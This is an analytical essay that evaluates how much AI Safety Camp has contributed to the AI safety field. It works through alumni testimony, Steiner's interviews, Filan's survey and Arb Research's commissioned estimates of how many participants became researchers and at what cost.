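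Kwa's deeper objection was to counting papers or researchers at all, because the value of research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few pieces of work account for most of the total. If one programme produces ten papers worth 1 unit each, and another produces nine worth nothing and one worth 100, the second has done ten times as much good with the same number of papers. Kwa therefore thought that the total value of the research mattered more than the number of new researchers, the figure the organisers were quoting from Arb's assessment. As the camp's direct output seemed small, Kwa suggested adding up what alumni of the last two years went on to produce, but did not have time to do it.

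Linda Linsefors largely agreed. Linsefors said that most of the camp's value comes from what participants learn, and that many alumni have publications the camp does not list. Linsefors gave the example of Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the workshop paper that had failed to impress Kwa and has since published a good deal more. Linsefors also accepted that the camp would be in trouble if it had no very successful alumni, but was less certain how far such alumni would have succeeded without it.

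The heavy tail makes that uncertainty worse. If one paper accounts for half the value, the total depends largely on a single judgement, such as whether someone else would have run the CoinRun experiment a year later. Misjudging the camp's contribution to a few projects would matter much less if most projects were equally valuable. Following alumni for longer, as Kwa proposed, would catch more of the important work, but the camp's contribution to that work becomes harder to judge with each year that passes.

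Kwa did not have the time or expertise to judge most of the camp's posts, but compared one from AISC8 with an earlier post of Kwa's own that it cited. The AISC8 post was about soft optimization, the study of AI systems that pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme. Kwa's post had taken 9 person-weeks, and Kwa thought it not quite good enough to publish. The camp's post seemed slightly worse to Kwa, who estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks: four people working half-time for 12 weeks, plus some of team leader Jeremy Gillen's time.

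A member of the team, who had worked about ten hours a week, called this a significant overestimate and put the figure at 12 to 15 person-weeks. AI Safety Camp lists five participants besides Gillen. At ten hours a week for 12 weeks, five people would have worked 600 hours, or 15 full-time weeks, and four people would have worked 12 full-time weeks, which matches the member's range. The post therefore took between 1.3 and 2.7 times as much work as Kwa's, depending on which estimate is right. Neither estimate comes from a record of hours.

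The team also spent much of that time learning the subject. The member said they were beginners and had to fit the work around other commitments. By their own account, they spent most of the project discussing the foundations of the theory of agents and working through toy examples. An assessor who judges the project by the quality of the post per hour worked gives no credit for this learning, which the organisers consider the main purpose of the camp. Two of the five, Simon Fischer and Benjamin Kolb, went on to work at AISC9 on designs for AI agents that do not maximise anything.

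## What alumni and outside interviewers say the camp changed

If most of the camp's value lies in what participants learn, an assessor has to ask them about it, because their papers and posts won't show it. In early 2022, Charlie Steiner interviewed "a sample" of participants and mentors without the organisers' help, and described the interviews in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (Steiner, 2022). Steiner does not say how many people were interviewed or how they were recruited, and those who enjoyed the camp may have been more willing to talk. The sample included nobody from AISC6, the edition then running, so the findings apply to earlier editions.

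The organisers missed their chance to be interviewed. Remmelt Ellen had thought Steiner was contacting the organisers of many programmes, and apologised in a long reply to the post. Ellen also saw an advantage in not having talked, because a conversation might have drawn Steiner towards the organisers' idea of what the camp was for.

### What Steiner's interviews changed

Before the interviews, Steiner thought about 35% of the camp's value came from signalling (giving future employers and collaborators honest evidence of one's ability), 25% from the research itself and 15% from learning. Afterwards, Steiner attributed 35% to testing fit (finding out whether AI safety research suits you), 30% to signalling and only 15% to research. Everyone Steiner asked acknowledged that the camp was short and that they had wanted to make something they could be proud of rather than something as ambitious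 as possible. They often valued what they had learned about themselves more than what they had learned about AI.

The percentages are one person's impressions. They are also only shares of the camp's value and don't show how large that value was, since a nearly useless camp and an excellent one could both owe 35% of their value to testing fit. Steiner also wondered whether "testing fit" was too neat a description, because some participants may have been trying out the field to make it easier to enter. Someone who tests their fit may learn that they should do something else, whereas someone who finds it easier to enter the field may do so sooner, or when they otherwise wouldn't have.

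Steiner counted it as a success when people decided that alignment research was not for them. An alumnus who posts as branperr gives an example in the discussion under Remmelt and Linsefors (2024), *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. The camp helped branperr find out that policy research was the wrong choice, and it was very valuable to branperr's research partner, who became a professional researcher. A count of new researchers would include at most the partner, and would leave out the few years in the wrong job that branperr may have avoided.

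Mentoring mattered less to participants than Steiner had expected. Most mentors put in few hours, giving occasional advice and proofreading the final report, so the teams made their own decisions. The AISC5 team that studied goal misgeneralization may have been an exception, since it thanked two outside researchers for guidance throughout. At AISC6 the mentors proposed the projects, but Ellen reported that at least half of the teams ended up exploring something other than what their mentors had planned. About three mentors were slightly negative about the experience, and another three were somewhat to very positive.

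The participants impressed Steiner with how much they knew about AI safety and with their useful technical skills. They had typically been thinking about alignment for one to three years. Steiner thought the camp, on average, made research feel more real to them and made them more confident that they could contribute. Several came away excited about new ideas only loosely related to their projects. But Steiner warned that the selection effect makes it hard to credit the camp with this.

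Steiner also thought that people who are unsure of themselves benefit most. If so, the camp may not have made the most difference to the skilled, well-read people who most impressed an interviewer.

Ellen agreed with the new percentages, at least for the first five editions, but thought they left out networking. Contacts made at the camp had mattered a lot to some alumni's careers, though Ellen couldn't see how to give networking its own percentage when it overlapped so much with signalling and testing fit. Ellen also expected a few extreme cases to matter a great deal, for better or worse. A team might open up a neglected line of research, or one participant might cross another's boundaries at an end-of-camp party that the organisers failed to monitor. Finally, Ellen thought the research could serve a purpose even if its results were worth little, because people may have to attempt research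 seriously to find out whether they are any good at it.

Another organiser, who had not been involved in 2022, later came across the post and found it reassuring that Steiner's view matched their own. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because Steiner and the organisers had formed their views largely by talking to participants.

One reply to Steiner came from a 61-year-old writer who did not intend to become a researcher and had joined a team designing a role-playing game about alignment. The writer had learned enough to feel less knowledgeable than at the start, made friends, and planned to use much of the material in a novel. A count of papers or safety jobs would not include these outcomes, and their value is hard to judge.

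### The camp's scores in Daniel Filan's survey

Daniel Filan's survey from June and July 2022 allows a comparison between the camp and other ways of learning about the field. Filan had people promote it without revealing who was behind it, so that respondents would not be kind to Filan's own podcast. The invitation, *Quick survey on AI alignment resources* (2022), mentions only "an external collaborator". The 99 people who gave usable ratings selected the resources they had spent more than half an hour on and rated each from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful).

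In their appeal for AISC10, the organisers told donors that the camp had topped the survey's list for average usefulness. That is true of the respondents as a whole, but very few of them had rated the camp. Filan's summary doesn't give the number, although it is possible to work out an upper limit. Filan also ranked resources by total usefulness, which is the average rating multiplied by the number of raters, and the camp did not make the top six. Everything below the top six had a total of 85 or less. The camp's average was 3.4, so at most 85 ÷ 3.4 = 25 people can have rated it. The same calculation gives a limit for each group of respondents:

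| Respondents | Camp's average | Closest rival | Most people who can have rated the camp |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| All | 3.4 ± 0.2 | Conversations with researchers at conferences, 3.1 ± 0.2 | 25 |
| Trying to move into technical alignment work | 3.5 ± 0.3 | A machine-learning bootcamp, 3.5 ± 0.4 | 14 |
| Spending time on technical alignment problems | 3.2 ± 0.3 | Conversations with researchers at conferences, 3.2 ± 0.3 | 9 |
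| Paid to do technical alignment research | 3.7 ± 0.3 | A newsletter on alignment research, 3.2 ± 0.4 | 5 |

The groups overlap, and the figure after each ± is the standard error, which estimates how far the average might be off because few people answered. Among all respondents, the camp scored 0.3 higher than conversations at conferences. The standard error of that difference is about √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28, so the camp could easily have come first by luck. The 3.7 from paid researchers is weak evidence, because whole-number ratings from five or fewer people average 3.7 only if three people answered, two giving the camp a 4 and one a 3.

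Filan also asked how likely respondents were to recommend each resource to a friend who was getting into the field and hadn't read widely. A score of 3 meant a probability of 60–80%, and 4 meant anything higher. People trying to enter the field gave the camp 3.0 ± 0.9. On this scale, an error that large means that at most five of them rated the camp. Ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 0, for example, would produce that error. Paid researchers gave the camp 3.0 ± 0.5. Both groups were more likely to recommend AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, which scored 3.7, and Robert Miles's videos, which scored 3.4. The camp's lower scores are not a strong criticism, because the question was about friends who hadn't read widely, and Steiner thought the camp suited people who had already done their reading.

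The usefulness ratings also come from people who chose to spend about a hundred hours on the camp, whereas people could rate a book after half an hour with it. Filan later acknowledged that when a few people use something and all of them like it, nobody can tell whether those who stayed away would have liked it too. The survey is good evidence that some respondents found the camp very useful, but it didn't include a question about what they would have done otherwise.

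### What alumni say would have happened

Alumni who have publicly described what difference the camp made to them range from some who credit it with a career they might never have had to some who call it a waste of time.

Lucius Bushnaq makes the largest claim, saying in January 2024 that there was a good chance Bushnaq would never have become an AI safety researcher without AISC6, and that MATS could not have replaced it. About a year later, Bushnaq said on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page that, without the camp, getting a job in the field would probably have taken at least a year longer and plausibly would never have happened. The second account is a little more cautious, but both leave open whether the camp brought Bushnaq into the field or sped up a career that would have happened anyway. Bushnaq also gave the camp €5,000 when it was short of money, which is consistent with both accounts.

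Kai Williams, who took part in 2024, also describes the camp as a way into AI safety that probably wouldn't have existed otherwise. An AISC3 alumnus who signs as Sam ran a survey on scenarios for existential risk from AI with collaborators met at the camp, and says this probably wouldn't have happened without it.

JJ Hepburn thinks the camp probably brought forward full-time work in the field by at least 18 months. Hepburn took part in AISC3, helped to organise AISC4 and then joined Linda Linsefors at AI Safety Support, so Hepburn is something of an insider. Ariel Gil estimates at least a year. Both estimates imply that the camp sped up careers in AI safety that would have happened anyway.

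Other alumni describe the camp as an important step but don't estimate what would have happened without it. Marcel Mir calls it a "gate into AI governance" and was about to move to Brussels for a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology. In the discussion under the assessment by Holton and Yagudin, Jacques Thibodeau describes leaving a job and then spending four months on study and a camp project. The project's mentors spent a lot of time at EleutherAI, an open research community, so Thibodeau did too, and took an introductory course as a result. Thibodeau then did two rounds of MATS and about a year of funded independent research, so the camp shares the credit with these later steps.

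Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research and an alumnus, mainly got a "hero licence" from the camp, Leech's term for encouragement from other people and less uncertainty about whether to try. Leech guessed that perhaps a quarter of the people in the same edition needed one, and that meeting in person makes this effect about 20 times stronger. The participants Steiner spoke to tended to think they would prefer a remote camp, though they had not tried both formats. They may have needed less encouragement than Leech did. Leech also suspected that people who need it may be worth less to the field, because so much research depends on independence and conviction.

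Some alumni describe smaller effects. Marius Hobbhahn learned a lot in the 2021–22 edition, which influenced a decision to go deeper into AI safety, but got more out of MATS. Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, found the camp "somewhat useful" as a start and now considers the views held at the time pretty dumb. Both still thought the camp was worth running because it cost so little.

The most negative account came from a participant in the most recent completed edition who regretted joining. Linsefors passed on the complaint and took it seriously, but thought it was clearly outweighed by the many alumni who kept saying how useful the camp had been. That comparison is biased in the camp's favour, because an organiser who works in AI safety keeps running into the alumni who stayed in the field, while someone who concluded that the camp had wasted three months has little reason to get in touch.

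Bushnaq's second account, Hepburn's, Gil's and Mir's are all comments on a fundraiser, and Thibodeau commented on an assessment published when the camp was close to running out of money. Alumni who wanted the camp to survive therefore also had a good reason to write. One donor, who signs as Jason, made an offer partly because of the strong comments from alumni. Ellen copied Gil's remarks to the top of the page and added Thibodeau's story to a list of anecdotes. Ellen also asked for bad experiences, but a fundraiser is an awkward place to share them. The public testimony shows that some people credit the camp with a great deal, but not what proportion of the several hundred participants they are.

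### What alumni can know about themselves

Alumni have information that nobody else can look up. For example, Hepburn knows what other plans there were before AISC3, and Bushnaq knows which other programmes seemed realistic in 2022. Alumni can also explain how the camp helped. If Leech needed encouragement and Gil needed a project that could later attract funding, an assessor who looks only at skills or publications will miss part of the effect.

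Alumni can only guess what would have happened without the camp. They may give it too much credit because they remember it, or too little because encouragement is easy to forget once they are confident. Tristan Williams, who led a team in 2024, says on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page that two team members went from being quite interested in AI safety to focusing on it. At least one of them told Williams that the project was a significant part of that step, but Williams still had no idea what the counterfactual impact was.

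The same problem arises at better-funded programmes. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. It warns that successful and engaged alumni were much more likely to answer, and treats what respondents credit to MATS as their own view rather than a controlled estimate.

Counting alumni among established researchers doesn't help much either. Bushnaq thought that four of the six people then on Apollo Research's interpretability team had been to the camp. That high proportion could mean that the camp makes researchers, or that most people who were going to become researchers attended it first, since for years it was one of the few programmes they could join.

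### The careers Arb Research singled out

For their January 2024 assessment, Holton and Yagudin used what alumni said and also looked up what participants in AISC4 to AISC6 had published and where they worked. Among those whose careers plausibly turned towards AI safety after the camp, they chose Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as a typical example. They thought Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, had had the most impact. The assessment does not include Roger's or Mallen's own account of what the camp changed, so it is unclear how much the camp caused the change in their careers.

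Holton and Yagudin gave the camp less credit for Michael Pokorny's career than for Roger's. Pokorny went from software engineering at Google to the Superalignment team at OpenAI. A count of alumni in safety jobs would give both careers equal weight.

They also named two of the survey respondents who had called the camp pivotal. They chose Bushnaq as the one who appeared to have had the most impact and Leech, then a doctoral student in AI at the University of Bristol, as the typical example. Leech was also a director of Arb Research, which Holton and Yagudin disclosed. Leech did stay involved, and wrote an editorial for Arb's 2025 review of the field's technical work that grew so long it became a separate piece. Still, a doctoral student who co-founded a research consultancy seems an odd choice of typical participant. It is also unclear how Holton and Yagudin decided whose impact was greatest,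 because they avoided judging the quality of anyone's research.

### The value of starting sooner

An estimate that counts only conversions would leave out Hepburn and Gil, since both expected to work in AI safety eventually. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to this kind of estimate in the discussion under Arb's assessment. He said that much of MATS's impact comes from people who might have entered the field anyway but would have taken much longer to become competent. Researchers take a long time to train and often need an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors, and many people drop out along the way. Kidd thought that without MATS, its fellows would apply for a grant, move to a city with other researchers and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

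Linsefors accepted this as a description of MATS's fellows but not of the camp's participants, many of whom keep their jobs and join from home. Linsefors thought that, without the camp, a lot of participants would have moved from studying AI safety to working on it either later or not at all. In Arb's own survey, a third of respondents said that the camp had nudged them in a direction they were already going, so the camp may well hasten such moves more often than it causes them.

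Ten people who each start full-time research a year sooner add as much as one convert who does research for ten years, but only if the ten still stop working when they would have without the camp. If each of them instead does ten years of research and then leaves, the camp has only moved those years forward, which adds nothing if research is equally valuable whenever it happens.

Many people in AI safety think that earlier research is worth more, because there may not be long before AI becomes dangerous. In the discussion under Holton and Yagudin, Joel Becker pointed to a cost-effectiveness model that discounts research by 20% a year. At that rate, a year of research that starts today counts as 1, the next as 0.8 and the one after as 0.64. The converted person's ten years are then worth

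1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.5

If the other ten people still stop on the same date, each gains one year at full value, for a total of 10. If their careers stay the same length, each gains the first year but loses a heavily discounted one at the end, for a net gain of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.9, per person. The example assumes that everyone is equally productive throughout.

| Value of later research | Ten people start a year sooner and stop on the same date | Ten people start a year sooner and also stop a year sooner | One person converted for ten years |
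|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same as today | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Falls by 20% a year | 10 | 8.9 | 4.5 |

Ten accelerations are worth about twice as much as one conversion if research is urgent, but may be worth much less if it isn't. The comparison also depends on how long people stay. At the 20% discount, a convert who leaves after two years adds 1.8 discounted years of work, which is less than two people add by starting a year sooner and stopping when they would have anyway.

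Kidd had a stake in the argument, because MATS takes people who are further along and would look worse if only conversions counted. But Sam Holton agreed with Kidd's account of how people enter the field. Holton explained that, to keep its estimate conservative, Arb had generally treated effects it couldn't measure or model well as negligible, and hoped to model the choice between conversion and acceleration later. Arb's estimate therefore leaves out the 18 months that Hepburn credits to the camp, the year that Gil credits to it, and any similar gains among alumni who have never said what they would have done without it.

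## How many new researchers Arb Research credited to the camp

Holton and Yagudin estimated the camp's impact by counting conversions. Their conversion rate of 5–10% depends mostly on a judgement about the careers of eight people. Nobody else seems to have published an estimate of this rate.

### Why Arb counted people

The reasoning comes from economics. Simple models of economic growth break innovation down into several inputs, and Holton and Yagudin do the same for a research field:

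field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Effort includes the hours people work each week. Productivity is the quality of the work a researcher does in a given time, and allocation is how well the field matches researchers to projects, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. All three have a ceiling, since a day has only so many hours, a researcher can become only so productive, and allocation cannot exceed 1. The number of researchers has no ceiling. Holton and Yagudin quote the economist Chad Jones, who similarly argues that better education and better use of talent can't drive a whole economy's growth for ever, but population growth can.

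That argument is about the very long run, but a donor wants to know what one more camp would do. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a 2% increase in any of them raises the total by 2%. Suppose a field has 400 equally productive researchers. A camp that turns eight more people into researchers increases their number by 2%. A camp that makes 40 of the existing researchers 20% more productive does as much good, even though productivity, unlike the number of researchers, has a ceiling. The ceilings would matter only if the field were already close to them.

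Holton and Yagudin set the other factors aside partly because they thought these effects too hard to measure. Their better reason is that such a short programme probably can't change anyone's effort, productivity or allocation for long. They are probably right about effort, because participants stop working the extra hours when the camp ends, but they may be wrong about allocation. Someone who finds out in three months whether research suits them may spend years in a more suitable job as a result.

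### What the estimate assumes

Holton and Yagudin assume that more safety research is good. They also assume, without testing it, that the camp has no negative effects on its participants or the field. Some harms to individuals are on record, such as the time wasted by the participant who regretted joining. Gavin Leech, one of Arb's directors, added in the discussion under the assessment that rejection also harms applicants, mostly unsure ones who feel they need encouragement.

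Harm to the field could be more serious. Commenting on Remmelt and Linsefors, Peter Barnett worried that the camp's projects on restricting AI would make people in AI safety seem "crazy, uninformed, or careless", and that newcomers might not know how unusual the views behind these projects were. He still thought the camp was probably good on balance. Remmelt Ellen replied that each project had a carefully limited scope. One team, for example, would assess possible campaigns aimed at Congress but not carry any out. These were AISC9 projects, so Barnett's worry doesn't apply to the earlier participants whom Arb tracked, but it is a reason for caution in using their results to predict the effect of later camps.

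Holton and Yagudin also assume that established researchers gain nothing from the camp after it ends, and that conversion is its most important effect. These two assumptions probably make the camp look less useful than it is, but ignoring harm has the opposite effect.

### A survey and a search

Arb surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 of about 249 people replied. It asked how involved they had been in AI safety before and after the camp, and what the organisers could improve. To encourage honest answers, Arb promised not to share anyone's anecdotes without permission.

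To offset the bias in survey replies, Arb also looked up the careers and publications of 101 participants from AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6. Holton and Yagudin chose these editions because all three were online and enough time had passed for people to publish. But less than two years had passed since AISC6, so the search probably came too early for some of its participants.

Tracking includes people who would never have filled in a form, but it replaces participants' own knowledge of their plans with an outsider's guess.

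### From 21 people to eight

Holton and Yagudin first looked for participants who had published nothing about AI before the camp and at least one piece afterwards, not counting the camp project or any work that followed from it. They found 21 among the 101, or 20.8%.

As a conversion rate, 20.8% is optimistic, as Holton and Yagudin acknowledge, because it assumes that none of the 21 would have published without the camp. A student who attends the camp and starts a doctorate that autumn will probably publish a first paper within a few years anyway. The 21 may also include people whose publications were about AI but had little to do with safety.

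For a more conservative figure, Holton and Yagudin removed from the 21 anyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed course towards AI safety after the camp.

Arb's filter may not be the right way to separate converts from the rest. It removes experienced machine-learning researchers, but one who had never considered working on safety could be a convert, and would bring more skill than most. It keeps people with no research experience, including those just starting out, who were due to publish their first paper around then. It also keeps people who had already decided to work on AI safety but had not yet done any research. Many of Charlie Steiner's interviewees had thought about the subject for years without doing any. Holton and Yagudin recognise the problem, and warn that people who seem to have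 entered the field suddenly may not have needed the camp to do so.

In the survey, 4 of the 24 respondents (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Holton and Yagudin thought 16.7% was probably too high, because converts are more likely than other participants to answer. So they also calculated the rate assuming that nobody who ignored the survey was a convert, which gives 4 of 249, or 1.6%.

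| Evidence | Count | Rate | What would make it the true conversion rate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| First publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% | None of the 21 would have published without the camp |
| Survey replies calling the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% | Respondents are typical of all participants and right about themselves |
| Plausible change of career | 8 of 101 | 7.9% | All eight are converts and nobody else is |
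| Survey replies, counting silence as no conversion | 4 of 249 | 1.6% | None of the other 225 is a convert, and the four are right about themselves |

Holton judged 7.9% the most reasonable of these and used it to estimate, with 70% confidence, that a camp run "as is" would have a conversion rate of 5–10%.

The 1.6% figure looks like a minimum, but it could still be too high if some of the four would have entered the field anyway. It is also hard to reconcile with the tracking. If the eight people Arb identified are converts, the rate among all 249 participants is at least 8 ÷ 249, or 3.2%, even if no other edition produced any.

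The survey can also show what the final estimate implies about people who didn't reply. If a fraction r of the 225 non-respondents were converts, the overall rate is

(4 + 225r) / 249

For this to fall between 5% and 10%, r has to be between about 4% and 9%, which means that between 8 and 21 converts did not answer. That seems possible, since most people ignore surveys. But Holton's estimate requires at least twice as many converts among people who did not answer as among those who did.

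### How far to trust the range

Holton uses 101 past participants to predict what will happen to future ones, so chance affects the prediction. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small counts, gives a 95% range of about 4% to 15% for 8 people out of 101. At 70% confidence, the level Holton chose, the range is about 5.6% to 11.2%. That is slightly wider than Holton's 5–10%, even though it allows only for chance and assumes that Arb classified everybody correctly. Holton's range leaves no room for mistakes about who was a convert, so 70% confidence looks too high unless Holton had other grounds for narrowing the range.

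Mistakes of that kind are likely. Holton and Yagudin describe the eight as people who "plausibly" changed course, but the 7.9% treats each of them as a certain convert and everyone else as certainly not one. A more careful calculation would give each person a probability. With an average probability of q for the eight, r for the other 13 who published for the first time and s for the remaining 80, the expected conversion rate is

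(8q + 13r + 80s) / 101

Nobody knows the right probabilities, but trying a few invented values shows how much depends on them:

| The eight (q) | The other 13 (r) | The remaining 80 (s) | Expected conversion rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 7.9% (Arb's calculation) |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 9.2% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% | 12.9% |

If each of the remaining 80 has even a 5% chance of being a convert, that adds four converts on average, half as many as Arb found in total. Some of the 80 probably are converts, because Arb looked for publications and much AI safety work doesn't lead to any. An engineer who builds tools for other researchers may never be an author. Someone who advises a government or drafts technical standards may publish nothing under their own name, and companies keep some of their research private.

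Holton and Yagudin's rule about follow-on work could also exclude the people for whom the camp mattered most. If Lucius Bushnaq had published only on modularity, the subject of his AISC6 project, the rule would have excluded him from the 21, even though he thinks the camp may well have made the difference. The rule makes more sense for finding people who went on to do something independent of the camp than for finding everyone the camp brought into the field.

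The count also errs on the high side, because one publication does not make someone a researcher for life. Holton and Yagudin do not say how many of the eight published more than once or how long they stayed in the field.

A comparison group would help with many of these problems. Arb had no information on similar people who did not attend the camp, so it could count how many participants began to publish but had to guess how many would have done so anyway. Reading 21 careers closely is better than making no adjustment, but readers have to trust the judgement of the assessors, who named only two of the eight, Fabien Roger and Alex Mallen, and did not explain why they rejected each of the other 13.

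Holton and Yagudin also made two small errors, neither of which affects the 5–10% figure. They count four survey respondents who called the camp pivotal when calculating the rate, but five when choosing examples. With five, the survey rate would be 20.8% and the lowest estimate 2.0%. They also say that 48 of the 101 tracked participants, or 48.5%, had published something on AI or AI safety, but 48 of 101 is 47.5%, and 48.5% would be 49 people.

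If 48 is right, 27 people had published but were not among the 21. They had either published before the camp or published only their camp project and follow-up work. The more of them had published beforehand, the stronger the evidence that the camp attracts people who are already researchers.

### Training people to lead projects

Ryan Kidd of MATS thought it was a mistake to leave out people who learn to lead research. In Kidd's view, the AI safety field has plenty of competent software engineers trying to get in, and its size is limited mostly by the number of people who can choose a worthwhile project and run it. Several MATS alumni had told MATS that AI Safety Camp helped them develop as research leads. Kidd compared this with how doctoral students and postdocs supervise others on their way to becoming professors.

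If Kidd is right, a count of new researchers could miss most of the camp's effect. Suppose a field has 50 research leads who can each take on four newcomers, and 300 newcomers want to join. Only 200 can start, and that number rises by four with each additional lead but not with additional newcomers. Arb would count a newcomer who went on to publish as a convert, but not a lead who had published before the camp.

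Holton called this a good idea for a follow-up and said it would need a model of how much students and mentors add to each other's work. Linda Linsefors had heard similar feedback from several leads in the most recent completed edition and was proud of it. Chris Leong gave a later example in a comment on Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a funding appeal from the winter of 2024–25. Leong had gained a great deal from taking part in 2020 but found leading a project even more valuable. Leong settled on a broader research direction as a result, and the team came up with ideas Leong would never have considered.

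The omission probably matters less for the editions Arb tracked than for later ones, which depend on less experienced leads. AISC9 had 26 projects, each of which gave at least one person practice in running a team. But Leong and the alumni Kidd mentioned are only a handful of people, and nobody has counted how many leads went on to run research elsewhere.

### What else the survey found

Of the 24 people who replied to Arb, 17 (70.8%) were working in AI safety or had a side project there. One respondent had left the field, and another was still hoping to enter it. The 70.8% is not a success rate for the camp, because only 12 respondents said the camp had been pivotal or had nudged them. At least 5 of the 17 were therefore working on AI safety without crediting the camp in either way (or at least 4, if five people rather than four called it pivotal). People who still care about AI safety are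 also more likely to answer a survey about an AI safety programme.

The tracking is broader but measures something slightly different. Of the 101 people tracked, 67 had written something about AI or AI safety, counting forum posts. Many camp teams publish a post at the end, so some of the 67 may have written nothing else.

Of the 20 respondents who answered a question about applications, 14 had mentioned their camp project when applying for something later. This is good evidence that they considered the project worth showing to an employer or funder, but weaker evidence that it helped, because applicants with little experience tend to list whatever they have. Two of the 14 believed their work at the camp had been crucial to getting grants and safety jobs. Of the 23 people who rated the camp's value to their career from 1 to 5, 7 (30%) gave it the top mark.

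The median respondent had interacted with five others from the camp since it ended, and several reported 10 to 15 such interactions. The median number of people respondents would feel comfortable contacting was also five. Two respondents had begun new AI safety work with people from the camp, unrelated to their original project. These results support Ellen's view that the camp is a good place to make contacts, but Arb did not ask whether people would have made similar contacts elsewhere.

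Most written comments were positive. Participants liked working with people who shared their interests and having the support they needed to begin a project. The very few who reported bad experiences were frustrated with how their project turned out or how their team was organised. Participants who dropped out early might have said otherwise, but they had little reason to reply.

The results surprised Holton, who had expected that almost everyone would have been on the way to AI safety research without the camp and that real changes of direction would be hard to find. Linsefors, who had commissioned the assessment partly to test the organisers' own beliefs, said it had found nothing surprising so far.

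### Whether a paid assessment can be independent

The organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the assessment, with money they had raised separately from the camp's budget. Ellen disclosed the amount in the discussion under the assessment, after a reader asked about the cost and Holton declined to give a figure for similar work.

Arb directors Leech and Misha Yagudin are both alumni of the camp. According to Ellen, Leech deliberately stood back and chose Holton, who had no connection with the camp, to lead the work. Yagudin co-wrote the assessment. Holton and Yagudin later added a note to the post disclosing the directors' ties to the camp. Arb also published the assessment on the forum LessWrong, where it disclosed that the organisers had commissioned the work but did not include the note about the directors. Readers there can infer the connection from a list of alumni's jobs, which includes two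 founders of Arb.

Within two days, Thomas Kwa objected that the assessment was not independent because it was commissioned. Ellen agreed that the concern was valid. The organisers had asked Arb at an introductory call to do neutral research without their interference, but Ellen still advised readers to take the result "with a grain of salt" and to look for unsound premises. Bushnaq also thought that an assessment commissioned by someone else would be better evidence, but wondered who would have paid for one.

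Oliver Habryka, who had considered the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended against a grant, thought the payment mattered a lot. Habryka believed that even people who sincerely try to be independent very rarely say anything strongly negative in public about whoever is paying them. Habryka would have trusted an assessor more if it had a long record of clearly neutral reports on paying clients.

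Linsefors answered that the organisers were unlikely to hire Arb again whatever it found, so Arb would not lose future work from them by being critical. Habryka thought this helped only a little, because people feel indebted to those who have already paid them and Arb would want work from other clients. Ellen agreed, and did not expect commissioned assessors to often criticise an organisation whose staff they had been talking to. Linsefors replied that the organisers had asked for an honest assessment and would not have wanted Arb to hide anything bad, but accepted that outsiders could not know this.

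Both are probably right. Nothing suggests that the organisers tried to influence the result, and when Holton and Yagudin could choose between estimates, they chose a fairly low one. They rejected 20.8% and 16.7%, published the 1.6% that a less scrupulous consultancy might have left out, and gave no credit for effects they couldn't measure. They also said that the apparent converts might not have needed the camp.

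Habryka's concern applies more to what Arb did not investigate. Holton and Yagudin assumed that the camp does no harm, which ruled out the finding a client would least like to read. They may have done this only to keep the model simple, but an assessor with no ties to the organisers would have been freer to ask whether the camp does harm. Unconscious bias could also have affected which 8 of the 21 they counted, and readers can't check that choice without the full list.

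Leech was one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Leaving out his reply would reduce the survey's conversion rate from 4 of 24 (16.7%) to 3 of 23 (13.0%). This would not change the final estimate much, because Holton relied mainly on the tracking.

### The second report

Arb was supposed to publish a second report, based on interviews with the camp's most successful alumni about how important the camp had been to them. Linsefors said in January 2024 that the organisers had asked for these interviews but had otherwise mostly let Arb decide how to do its work. The report would have partly answered Kwa's objection that a few people produce most of the value, since it would have focused on the alumni most likely to be among those few.

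Linsefors also expected the second report to help with alumni who had attended several programmes. If someone needed both the camp and MATS to become a researcher, each programme made the difference, and adding their totals together counts that person twice. Kidd thought the credit was often hard to divide. Linsefors said the organisers' solution was to have Arb ask these alumni, but did not yet know their answers.

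Arb does not appear to have published the second report. Ellen's appeal to donors for AISC11 about a year later listed papers, grants, organisations and jobs but mentioned neither a second report nor Arb's conversion rate. AI Safety Camp published much the same appeal on another forum, and it didn't mention them either. The organisers needed money and were quoting praise from alumni, so they would have had good reason to cite favourable interviews with the most successful alumni if Arb had published any by then.

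Arb may have carried out interviews without publishing them. Most of its work in 2025 was "again private", according to the copy of its website in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research Work Portfolio*, and it completed 37 projects that year. Holton and Yagudin listed several subjects for further study, including the quality of participants' research during and after the camp and why some of them never entered the field. Arb does not seem to have published anything on these subjects for the camp either.

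## What a new researcher cost, and whether that was good value

To put a price on each convert, Holton and Yagudin divided a year's budget for the camp by the number of participants it would turn into researchers:

cost per new researcher = annual budget / (participants × conversion rate)

They took budgets of $60,000 and $300,000, about 100 participants, and Holton's conversion rate of 5–10%.

| Annual budget | 5% converted (5 people) | 10% converted (10 people) |
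|---|---:|---:|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Their summary gives only the two middle results, $12,000–30,000 per new researcher. This leaves out a cheap camp that converts many people and an expensive one that converts few. Excluding those cases would make sense if a bigger budget reliably raised the conversion rate, but they offer no evidence that it does. The full range of $6,000–60,000 better reflects their uncertainty, though even that depends on a conversion rate in which Holton had only 70% confidence.

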